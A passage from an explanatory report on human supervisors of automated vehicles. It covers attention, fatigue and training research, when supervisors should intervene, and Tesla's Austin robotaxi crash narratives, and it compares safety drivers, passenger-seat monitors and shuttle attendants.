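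Gaze cameras can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver will act. Nearly all the drivers who hit an object on Volvo's test track had their eyes on the road in the final seconds, and most had expected the car to avoid it. A gaze camera would have detected nothing wrong, so although these cameras work well against phone use, they are a weak remedy for misplaced trust in the car.

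### Shift limits and fatigue programmes

Tiredness did not cause the Tempe crash. The driver had been driving for about 45 minutes, after an opportunity to sleep for seven hours. At the time, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break only after 4.5 hours. After the crash, it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a compulsory break after 2 hours. The new limits are sensible, but the Tempe driver would have complied with them.

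Limits such as a break every two hours are better suited to tiredness than to fading attention. Mackworth's volunteers were already performing worse after half an hour. Having two supervisors swap seats every 30 minutes would fit his results better, but each car would need two trained drivers and a safe place to stop.

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) groups the company's measures against driver fatigue into prevention, monitoring and mitigation. This order is sensible because schedules cannot guarantee that a driver has slept, so a company also needs a way to spot a drowsy driver and end the drive. The paper does not test whether drivers who work under the framework catch more errors.

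### Training, and what drivers believe about the software

Uber's drivers trained for at least three weeks. On a closed course, they practised with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, to learn to watch for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The Tempe driver had completed the programme, and NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash, but the training could not help a driver who was not watching the road.

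Training might do more by changing what supervisors expect of the software. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this with 96 drivers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. They modified an Infiniti Q50 so its automated steering could perform well or poorly. Half the drivers read that the steering would handle most bends and rarely need help, and the other half read that it might have difficulty with bends. The description matched the steering's actual performance for some drivers and contradicted it for others.

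Participants drove on public roads for about 45 minutes and then on a test track at 40 mph, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. On the seventh of twelve runs, the researchers staged a hazard without any alert. For some participants, a safety driver in the back seat used a second, hidden steering wheel to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking. For others, the car in front swerved away and revealed a vehicle that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

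The optimistic description made people less ready to intervene. It roughly tripled their odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to about 9). How well the steering worked made no detectable difference, so after nearly an hour's driving, people were still behaving according to what they had read.

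Neither the description nor the quality of the steering had a detectable effect on how long the emergency lasted. This result offers limited reassurance, because the researchers measured when the event ended, not when the driver responded. When the slow vehicle appeared, the adaptive cruise control could end the event by slowing the car without the driver's help. Several participants were watching the road but did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". In 13 cases across the two events, the participant had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after 6 s.

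After the surprise, participants kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away less, even though the researchers had told them there would be no more planned surprises. The share of time they spent looking away fell most during the video, by 8 percentage points. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall. Companies might therefore keep supervisors more attentive by staging a few failures than by telling them to be sceptical. The experiment did not follow participants beyond the session, so the effect may fade as supervisors travel more miles without a failure.

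There is evidence that experience with a system displaces what people read about it. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which people received correct, idealised or overly negative descriptions of adaptive cruise control. As they used the system, their beliefs converged on how it actually behaved. This helps when faults appear often, but if they are very rare, a supervisor's experience will mostly confirm that the software can be trusted.

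### Removing other tasks

The gauge experiment by Parasuraman's team gives the best support for removing side tasks, since people caught nearly all failures once they had nothing else to do. Compared with simply driving, the Virginia Tech drivers spent an extra 35% of the time looking away when watching a video, and an extra 64% when texting. A task that leaves the eyes free does much less harm. In the silent steering experiment, listening for letters delayed takeovers by only 0.1 to 0.2 s.

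Uber's lone drivers had to use a tablet as part of their job, which gave them a reason to look away from the road. NTSB acknowledged that the tablet was simpler than the old laptop, but concluded that a lone driver still had more to do than one whose colleague handled the notes. Giving the tablet to a second person was therefore an improvement, although the tablet played no part in the final minutes before the Tempe crash, when the driver was distracted by her own phone.

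But removing every official task also leaves the supervisor with long, empty stretches, and a bored person may look for something to fill them. A spoken log, recorded and typed up later, would keep the supervisor's eyes on the road and give them a reason to comment on the traffic. This seems worth testing, but the evidence here does not show whether it would keep anyone alert for a whole shift.

### When companies tell supervisors to act

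An attentive supervisor may still act too late if the company wants them to wait. Uber expected its drivers to take over only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. Several companies testing in California, by contrast, told drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary.

The choice can be expressed as a threshold. Let p be the probability that a crash will follow unless the supervisor acts, C the cost of that crash and N the cost of a needless intervention. Acting is worthwhile when

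p > N/(N + C)

If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, the supervisor should intervene once the probability of a crash reaches 1%. If managers complain about spoiled test runs, a needless intervention becomes worse for the supervisor. If it becomes ten times as bad, the supervisor will wait until the probability of a crash reaches about 9%, even though the danger to other road users is the same.

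Waiting is also risky because nobody can time a response exactly. Suppose a supervisor's timing varies around their target with a standard deviation of 0.5 s. If they aim to act 1.5 s before the last chance, they will be too late in about one in 700 emergencies. If they aim for 0.5 s before it, they will be too late in about one in six, and if they aim for the last chance itself, in one in two.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 alleges that Tesla trained its test drivers to hold back until the last possible moment so that it could gather data, according to the summary in SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. The plaintiff, Javier Medrano, managed the safety drivers of Tesla's test fleet in Houston. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that this fleet prepared for the robotaxi service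 that opened there in April 2026.

Medrano also alleges that he had to supervise far too many people. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, he was the only manager for 38 drivers across three shifts, although Tesla's own limit was 15 drivers per manager. His duties included auditing driving videos, weekly ride-alongs and being on call throughout the week, according to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026). He says he was so short of sleep that he answered a driver's call about a crash while asleep and could not remember it afterwards. If this is true, whatever limits Tesla set on drivers' hours did not protect their manager.

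These are still only Medrano's allegations, and he is suing for his job back and compensation. Tesla had not replied to a request for comment when Campbell (2026) reported on the suit on 28 July in *Fired Tesla Manager Says Full Self-Driving Cars Were 'Rolling Hazards'*. The first pre-trial conference is due on 19 November 2026. The court may never decide whether Tesla trained drivers to intervene late, because the case is about whether it fired Medrano for raising safety concerns.

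The alleged instruction would have an engineering purpose. If a driver takes over early, the company can't observe whether the software would have corrected itself. A safer way to find out is to let the driver take over and simulate the rest afterwards, as Google did in California. Such simulations rely on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, so they produce poorer data than letting the event play out. But letting it play out on a public road puts people at risk who have not agreed to take part in the test.

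### Would a stop-only supervisor be any more attentive?

A supervisor with only a stop button has to watch the road as closely as one at the wheel. Hazards look the same from either front seat, the software fails just as rarely, and a phone is just as tempting. If the Tempe driver had been in the passenger seat with a stop button, stopping would have been the right response to the hazard, but she would still have had to look up to see that it was needed.

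A company could require the monitor to keep constant pressure on a button, as with a dead man's handle, to confirm that they are awake and in position. This can give a false impression of readiness, because people can keep a finger pressed while watching television. The button would have to be combined with a gaze camera that covers the monitor's field of view, including the mirrors or screens they use to see behind the car.

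The stop-only role might make overreliance worse. The monitor sits in the passenger seat, without the wheel that may remind people that driving is still their job. Riders may also talk to the monitor. But the monitor doesn't have to choose between braking and swerving, which might leave more attention for the road. None of the experiments described here compared the two seats, so both possibilities are guesses.

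The two roles differ more clearly in how disruptive it is to act on a doubt. A safety driver who is unsure about a pedestrian can touch the brake, lose a few miles per hour and let the car continue. A monitor whose only command is a full stop has to halt the car in traffic, possibly with passengers aboard, and explain it afterwards. This makes N larger in the threshold formula, so the monitor will tend to wait for stronger evidence of danger. A control with a first position for gentle slowing and a second for full braking would reduce the disruption without giving the monitor a steering wheel.

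## What does the record of passenger-seat monitors show?

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is probably the best-documented case of a company carrying the public with a supervisor in the passenger seat. Tesla must report the service's crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and its descriptions of them have been public since May 2026. These reports cover only the crashes that monitors did not prevent, so they are better evidence of how monitors fail than of how often they fail.

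### The monitor's seat and controls in Austin

Tesla's Austin robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with about a dozen cars accompanied by human monitors, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2026 that some monitors rode in the cars while others worked remotely, so the monitor on board may not have been the only person watching.

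Tesla seems not to have published a description of the monitors' controls. McDee mentions a kill switch, and riders' videos from the first weeks show on-screen buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. Monitors often rode with a hand on the door-release button, which many observers took to be an emergency stop. It is not publicly known whether any of these controls operated the brakes without going through the driving software.

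One of the early videos appears to show a monitor using an on-screen button to stop the car as a delivery truck reversed towards the parking space the car was about to enter. A stop command suits a slow, visible hazard like this. Other videos showed robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically, and NHTSA contacted Tesla about them, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. A stop command could not have returned a car to its own side of the road. Federal crash data include such errors only if they end in a crash.

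In early September 2025, Tesla began putting the monitor in the driver's seat for trips that included a highway. The company described this as a cautious, self-imposed first step. The change makes physical sense because steering becomes more useful as speed rises, but the monitor's seat also affects which legal rules apply, so safety may not have been the only reason. From then on, a "safety monitor" in Austin might have had either a stop control or full controls.

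Tesla started withdrawing its monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company. Tesla counts its driverless miles from the same day, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla withdrew the monitors gradually, and they were still aboard in two crashes that March. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A monitor in such a car would not gain ordinary driving controls by changing seats.

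### The seventeen crash narratives

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential, including the narrative, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla had been the only ADS operator to do this for every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 narratives, which covered crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Each crash involved a Model Y in Austin with the ADS engaged and a monitor aboard.

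*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) contains the crash narratives, with a label on each. By these labels, third parties mainly caused eight of the crashes, the Tesla made contact with something while the automated driving system (ADS) was driving in seven, and a remote operator was driving in two. The speeds averaged 5.9 mph. Two crashes led to minor injuries. In one of these, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind and the monitor later sought medical evaluation. Tesla wrote the narratives, and NHTSA publishes them as submitted.

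The eight third-party crashes are of little use for comparing supervisors. In six of them, another vehicle hit the Tesla while it was stationary, usually at a red light or stop sign. In a seventh, the Tesla was creeping forward at 2 mph. A stop command could not have helped, and a safety driver could have avoided the crash only by seeing the danger coming from behind or the side and having somewhere to go.

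In the eighth crash, a car reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle towards the Tesla, which was doing 6 mph. The ADS slowed and steered left, but the other car still hit the Tesla's right side. A safety driver might have sounded the horn, but a passenger-seat monitor would have had to reach across to do so.

### Where could a stop have helped?

The seven contacts that occurred with the ADS engaged are more informative. The table gives the distance each car would have needed to stop from its reported speed, assuming the same 1.5 s delay and 7 m/s² braking as the earlier examples. The last column is a judgment based on short narratives.

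| What the Tesla did | Speed | Distance to stop | Could a prompt stop have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed into a wooden electricity pole | 1 mph | 0.7 m | Almost certainly |
| Hit a kerb with a rear tyre while reversing into a parking space | 2 mph | 1.4 m | Probably |
| Clipped a parked tow truck with its mirror | 4 mph | 2.9 m | Yes, but the car would have been stuck |
| Hit a metal chain at a parking-lot entrance | 6 mph | 4.5 m | Yes, if the monitor saw the chain |
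| Clipped a trailer hitch with its mirror | 18 mph | 17 m | Possibly |
| Hit a dog that ran into the road | 27 mph | 29 m | Unlikely |
| Punctured a tyre, then touched a kerb while pulling over | 17 mph | 16 m | Not with the puncture |

The collision with the pole is the clearest case. The car had begun to reverse because an alley was blocked. At 1 mph, it covered less than half a metre per second, so even a monitor who took 3 s to respond could have stopped it within 1.4 m, and the position of the monitor's finger can hardly have mattered. The most likely explanations are that the monitor wasn't looking backwards or expected the car to stop by itself.

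Seeing behind the car may also have been harder from the passenger seat. The right rear tyre, on the passenger's side, hit the kerb. Drivers normally angle the right-hand mirror for themselves, so a monitor who depends on it may not see that tyre at all. A company could fix this cheaply with an extra mirror or a camera image on the screen.

A Tesla squeezing between a tow truck and a parked car touched the truck with its left mirror. A safety driver sits beside that mirror, but a monitor in the passenger seat has to judge the gap from across the car. Stopping would have prevented the contact but left the car in the gap, and a monitor without driving controls would have needed the automated driving system or a remote operator to get it out.

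The chain was difficult for both the software and the monitor. The Tesla was turning left across oncoming traffic into a parking lot, so the monitor was probably watching the traffic. Waymo cars have hit such barriers too, and CBS News notes that the company recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 over software that caused crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. A company that knows of such a weakness can tell its monitors to look for chains at every parking-lot entrance, much as AVSC recommends reviewing known faults before each trip.

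In the trailer hitch case, steering would have saved almost no distance. At 18 mph, with the lateral acceleration used earlier, a car needs about 16 m, including the delay, to move 0.3 m aside and straighten up, compared with 17 m to stop. But a safety driver who was unsure whether the car would clear the hitch could have steered slightly away from it, whereas a monitor would have had to stop the car in the street, even though it might have cleared the hitch by a few centimetres.

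The monitor could have done little to prevent the other two contacts. The ADS had already slowed and steered away from the dog, which ran into the bumper, and a person with a 1.5 s delay is unlikely to have done better. In the case of the punctured tyre, the damage began when the car drove over uneven pavement. An immediate stop might have kept the car off the kerb, but it would have left the car in the traffic lane with a flat tyre.

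A prompt stop might therefore have prevented four or five of the seven contacts. A safety driver could have braked for the same ones, and steering would have given the driver a real advantage only at the hitch and perhaps the tow truck. If all the monitors held only a stop control, the lack of other controls explains few of these contacts. Most of the preventable ones went wrong earlier, when the monitor had to notice the hazard, decide to act or act in time. At highway speeds, the comparison between a stop control and full manual control could be quite different.

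### What Tesla leaves out of the narratives

Tesla does not give the monitor's seat in its narratives, so it is uncertain how many monitors were in the passenger seat. Press accounts disagree. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, puts the monitor in the front passenger seat, whereas Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts one behind the wheel in both crashes that happened during remote driving. According to Electrek, in all but one of its reports up to July 2026, Tesla either left the field for driver or operator type blank or entered an in-vehicle operator, which does not identify the seat.

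Tesla also does not state whether the monitor pressed anything. When it writes that the ADS "reduced speed", the software may have acted alone, or the monitor may have ordered a stop that came too late. These would be different failures and would need different remedies.

Records of safety drivers at the wheel are better in this respect. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, nearly all involving cars and other light vehicles. The analysis separates crashes in which the ADS was still engaged at impact from those in which the safety driver had intentionally switched it off. The yearly percentages for light vehicles imply about 270 crashes of the first kind and 90 of the second, so the driver had taken over before impact in roughly a quarter of them. Some of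 these drivers presumably acted too late, and a few may have made matters worse. The analysis has no separate category for passenger-seat monitors.

### Filings since March 2026

Tesla's total had grown to 43 crashes by November 2026, according to Motorhead's count from NHTSA data. Of these, 19 happened with monitors and 24 without anyone supervising on board. The number of crashes with monitors has grown by only two since March.

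These are probably a crash in April and one in August. In April, a pickup truck rear-ended a Tesla that was stopped at a stop sign with only a monitor aboard, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. In August, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a parking lot at 5 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The Cybercab could have stopped in less than 4 m, but the monitor may have seen only a puddle.

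In September 2025, a Tesla with a monitor aboard turned into a parking-lot entrance in Austin at 6 mph and hit a thin metal chain. In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas, apparently without a monitor, had the same kind of crash at 5 mph. One pair of crashes cannot establish how much monitors help, but the Austin crash illustrates that a monitor does not always prevent a collision, even when stopping the car would be enough.

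All 43 crashes happened at fairly low speeds. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. Tesla does its faster testing with a driver at the wheel and reports those crashes under Level 2 driver assistance. There were four such Cybercab crashes in September 2026, one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, but Tesla redacted the narratives. Comparing the two groups of crashes would confuse the effect of the supervisor's role with the effect of the type of road.

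Tesla's public statements are hard to reconcile with some of the filings. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports that Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in July 2026 that the reported incidents in those miles involved others hitting its stationary cars. But the Dallas car was moving when it hit the chain. In October, Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a car that hit a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph that September, and a rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla may not count an unconfirmed complaint as an injury.

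### The crashes that monitors prevented

Tesla has never published how often its monitors intervened, as McDee and Electrek pointed out in October 2025. Without that number, nobody can calculate how effective the monitors were.

Suppose the monitors failed to prevent five crashes that a prompt stop would have avoided. If they caught half of all such emergencies, there were 10 in total; if they caught 90%, there were 50; and if they caught 99%, there were 500. The crash reports would look the same in each case, even though the third would involve much better monitors and much worse software than the first.

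A count of stop presses would help, but some presses are needless, so Tesla would also have to estimate which ones prevented a crash, for instance with simulations like Google's.

If monitors had been preventing many crashes, we might expect the crash rate to have risen after they left. However, the cars without monitors seem to have crashed less often. Motorhead puts the driverless fleet's mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026, which gives about one crash every 83,000 miles, compared with the usual estimate of one every 57,000 miles for the monitored fleet.

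But this does not mean the monitors were useless. Tesla presumably removed them where and when it thought the software was ready, and the driverless cars ran newer software and did some of their driving in other cities. The difference is also small enough to arise by chance. Nobody can compare the two kinds of car over the same months either, because Tesla's October 2026 safety report leaves out miles driven with monitors, according to AutoGuide.

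### One crash every 57,000 miles

The estimate for the monitored fleet comes from February 2026, when several outlets divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 reported crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares the result with three figures for human drivers:

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that police recorded | 500,000 | About 9 times |
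| Minor collisions, by Tesla's own estimate | 229,000 | About 4 times |
| All crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | About 3.5 times |

The ratio ranges from 3.5 to 9 depending only on the benchmark. The highest ratio is the most misleading because it compares company-reported crashes with police-recorded ones. Companies must report an ADS crash to NHTSA if it causes certain property damage, whether or not police attend. Few private drivers would call the police after backing into a pole at 1 mph. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, go unreported to police. If 60% of all crashes were missing, one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles would mean one crash of any kind every 200,000 miles, which is the third benchmark.

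Even that human estimate may omit the slightest contacts. In 45% of the crashes that Waymo has reported to NHTSA, and 51% of those in Austin, the speed change was less than 1 mph. Tesla has not published the same figure. If half of its 14 crashes were that slight and the human estimate omitted such contacts, Tesla's comparable rate would be one crash every 114,000 miles, less than twice the human rate.

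The mileage is uncertain too. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) uses a figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and an estimate that the fleet had passed 800,000 by mid-January. Jacobs gives roughly 500,000 miles to November. Nine crashes had been reported by November, which is one every 78,000 miles if the fleet had driven 700,000 miles and one every 55,000 if it had driven 500,000.

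If the higher figure covers only paid miles, it also leaves out driving between rides. But the Tesla had no passengers in at least nine of the 17 crashes. Counting crashes on empty trips but not the miles driven on them makes the crash rate look worse than it was.

The small number of crashes adds further uncertainty. If 800,000 miles is right, the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, based on 14 crashes. This threefold range accounts only for chance.

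The human benchmarks include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, so removing the crashes that other drivers caused from Tesla's total alone would introduce a new bias. It would also cut that total by about half. Location also affects the comparison, because the national averages include long stretches of highway driving, whereas the robotaxis mostly drove on city streets, where minor collisions are probably more common per mile.

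The comparison is also biased in Tesla's favor because its fleet had monitors aboard when it crashed, as Electrek stressed in January 2026. The software alone would presumably have crashed more often, unless the monitors caused as many crashes as they prevented. There is no sign of that in the crash narratives, where the cars hit from behind were stopped or creeping for ordinary reasons, such as red lights and stop signs.

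Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids some of these problems, because both companies report to NHTSA. McDee divided Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by its 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash every 98,600 miles, with no monitor in the car. But in June 2025 NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe ADS crashes, so Waymo's total includes older crashes that might be too small to report today. It may also include crashes from supervised testing, although the mileage covers only driverless cars. Both problems would make Waymo's record look worse than it was, so the real gap between the companies was probably wider.

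Tesla has made mismatched comparisons in its own favour. Reuters found that it had compared airbag crashes in cars using its driver-assistance software with a federal rate for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. This exaggerated the software's safety about threefold. The comparison covered customers' cars, not the robotaxis, but it involved the same error of comparing severe crashes with a count that included milder ones.

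The Austin record therefore supports neither the claim that the monitored cars were nine times as dangerous as human drivers nor the claim that they were safer. Even a perfectly measured crash rate would be of little use for judging the monitors, because it reflects both their performance and the software's.

### Cruise, Yandex, Baidu and Pony.ai

Other companies put supervisors in the passenger seat before Tesla did. In January 2019, Yandex, a Russian technology company, gave rides in Las Vegas with the driver's seat empty and an engineer beside it. In late 2020, Cruise began testing in San Francisco with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car but had no ordinary driving controls. In April 2022, Beijing allowed the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai to carry passengers with a supervisor in the passenger seat, as one stage in a series of permits.

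Separate figures for crashes or interventions during phases with a passenger-seat monitor are hard to find. Public fleet-wide totals do not help much, because they also include cars with safety drivers or empty cars.

Even with better reporting, there may be too few emergencies to show how effective the monitors were. Companies tend to use passenger-seat monitors only briefly, after removing the safety driver and before running the car empty, when they already think the software is nearly ready. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles in this phase and its software makes one dangerous error every 20,000 miles. The monitors would face about five emergencies. If they resolved all five, their true success rate could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To measure it more precisely, a company would have to combine several fleets' records or stage as many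 failures as it needs on a closed course.

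## What do low-speed shuttles show about attendants?

Tesla's crash reports leave out what the monitor did. Attendants' actions are better documented on low-speed shuttles, where they have a stop button but no steering wheel. The NTSB investigated one shuttle collision in detail, and researchers have filmed and interviewed attendants at work.

### The attendant's controls and duties

NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) describes the controls of a Navya Arma, a shuttle with room for 15 passengers and a permitted top speed of 16 mph. Two emergency stop buttons are on the wall opposite the doors. Pressing either switches off the motor, applies three types of brakes and turns on the hazard lights.

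The attendant needs the hand-held controller for anything else. One button activates manual mode, which lets the attendant steer the shuttle and sound the horn. The controller also works as a dead man's handle, so releasing its control button applies the emergency brake. Attendants used it mainly for routine jobs, such as loading the shuttle onto a tow truck or driving around a parked vehicle, because the software could not leave its mapped path.

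Attendants also had to welcome passengers, operate the doors, request stops and report faults to Navya's control centre in France. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* divides the job into six roles: traffic controller and road safety educator, technician, "driver", psychologist, informant and supervisor. The gauge experiment described earlier, in which people missed most failures when they had other tasks, suggests that combining these roles makes attendants less attentive.

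### The Las Vegas collision

On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying the public, the shuttle turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley. Seven passengers and an attendant were aboard. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 m, began to slow at 30 m and stopped about 3 m away, as its designers intended. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution just before the shuttle stopped, when it was moving at 0.56 mph.

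The shuttle stood still for 11 s while the truck kept moving towards it. During that time the attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. The truck driver had seen the shuttle earlier and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He was watching a pedestrian in the alley and turned back to find his front tyre hitting the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

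The controller was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin, and the attendant never fetched it. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was the policy of Keolis, the company running the service. But when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be positioned to take control if needed.

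The attendant would probably have had enough time to sound the horn or reverse the shuttle if he had been holding the controller. The truck closed a gap of about 3 m in 11 s, an average of roughly 0.6 mph. Sounding the horn takes about a second, which would have left the truck driver about 10 s to stop. Reversing the shuttle 5 m at 0.5 m/s² takes 4.5 s, but the road behind it would have had to be clear, and the attendant would presumably have had to release the emergency stop first.

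The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room. The one contributing factor it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Afterwards, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available. Navya's control centre could technically have driven the shuttle from France, but the network delay made this unsafe, so Navya did not do it.

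This attendant noticed the hazard, decided to act and acted in time. He failed only at the fourth link, because his command was insufficient. The Tempe driver, by contrast, had full manual control but was not looking. A stop command could not help once the shuttle was stationary, but an earlier one might have. Even from 16 mph, braking at 3 m/s² takes less than 9 m, so pressing the button 30 m from the truck would have left the truck about 20 m of room. The attendant had little reason to press it then, because the shuttle was slowing normally.

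*When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues more broadly that stopping does not guarantee safety in complex, time-critical situations. Its examples include stationary automated vehicles that blocked fire stations in San Francisco.

### Columbus, Tokyo and Whitby

Three later incidents went wrong in other ways:

| | Columbus, Ohio, February 2020 | Tokyo, August 2021 | Whitby, Ontario, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
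| Speed | 7.1 mph before braking | About 1 mph at impact, by press accounts | Not in the official accounts |
| In control | Software | Attendant, with automatic braking active | Attendant, with automatic protections off |
| Attendant's action | None reported | Restarted the shuttle, then braked too late | Was driving when it hit a tree |
| Injury | Passenger fell from her seat | Pedestrian cut and bruised | Attendant seriously hurt |
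| Change afterwards | Seat belts, warnings, training, another manual remote | Manual speed control, more crew and guides | Pilot ended |

In Columbus, a shuttle's software braked for a fault that the attendant probably could not have seen. According to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), the manufacturer, EasyMile, traced the stop to a slight steering deviation, which broke one of the rules the shuttle must satisfy to keep moving. NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" (Smart Cities Dive, 2020) but adjusted the rules, within safety limits, to make sudden stops rarer. Attendants learned to look for outside causes of sudden stops and prevent them, though Smart Columbus warned passengers that some sudden stops would still occur.

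According to Toyota's (2021) incident analysis, the e-Palette shuttle in the Tokyo collision was turning right in the Paralympic athletes' village when it detected a person and stopped. The operator judged the junction safe and restarted the shuttle. As it moved off, the operator began to slow it manually, the sensors detected a pedestrian and activated the brakes, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes. The shuttle still hit the pedestrian, a visually impaired judo competitor, who had to withdraw from his event, according to BBC's *Tokyo 2020*.

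Electrek's *Toyota halts all e-Palette pods at 2020 Tokyo Paralympic Games* (2021) adds that the operator was using a joystick and that the shuttle hit the pedestrian at 1 or 2 km/h. A vehicle braking at 3 m/s² from 2 km/h stops within about 5 cm, so the shuttle had probably been going faster before the brakes came on, but Toyota's analysis gives no speed.

A supervisor who can move a vehicle can also move it at the wrong moment. In the Paralympic Village accident, the operator of a Toyota vehicle misjudged whether a junction was clear. Toyota still gave its operators more control over acceleration, slowing and stopping. It also raised the number of safety staff aboard from one to two, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021), and the number of guides at junctions from 6 to more than 20. The extra staff address the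 operator's error more directly than the added control does.

The Whitby crash was the most serious of the four and happened with no passengers aboard. The shuttle left the road and struck a tree while its 23-year-old attendant was driving it in manual mode, according to Global News. Durham Region Transit (2022) confirmed that the safety systems used in autonomous mode were not engaged. Daily Hive's *Self-driving bus crashes into GTA tree, critically injuring onboard attendant* (2021) reported that the shuttle was limited to 20 km/h (12 mph) in autonomous mode. Its speed at the time of the crash and the reason it left the road are not public.

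Nobody redesigned the Whitby shuttle after the crash. The pilot ended in February 2022, and the shuttle's manufacturer, Local Motors, was closing for unrelated reasons. An obvious precaution is to keep automatic braking active when the attendant drives, as Toyota's shuttle did, though this might not have stopped the Whitby shuttle from leaving the road.

In two of the four incidents, the attendant was driving the shuttle. A company therefore has to train attendants to drive with the controller as well as to watch the software. These incidents do not show that manual control is more dangerous than automation, because they are only a small selection of cases and nobody has published the miles driven in each mode.

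### How often attendants intervene

The most useful count comes from Fairfax County, Virginia. Hong, Klauer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*, studied an EasyMile shuttle that ran on public roads at up to 12 mph. They fitted it with five cameras and reviewed seven months of recordings around four types of event:

- In an emergency stop, the software braked to a halt at about 0.3 g, enough to slide an unbelted passenger off a seat.
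- In a soft stop, the attendant ordered a gentler halt, at about 0.05 g.
- In a circumvention, the attendant drove around an obstacle by remote control.
- In a traffic-signal conflict, the shuttle was still inside a junction when its light turned yellow or red.

Soft stops were the most frequent per mile, followed by circumventions and then emergency stops. Over the seven months, soft stops and circumventions became more frequent, while emergency stops became less frequent. Attendants had learned where the software was likely to brake hard, so they stopped the shuttle gently first. Operators in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also intervened more as their project went on, often for the passengers' comfort.

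An attendant can stop a shuttle gently only by anticipating the need to stop. From the Columbus shuttle's speed of 7.1 mph, braking at 0.3 g takes 1.1 s and 1.7 m, while braking at 0.05 g takes 6.5 s and 10 m. An attendant who waits until a pedestrian is 5 m away can no longer stop in time at the gentler rate.

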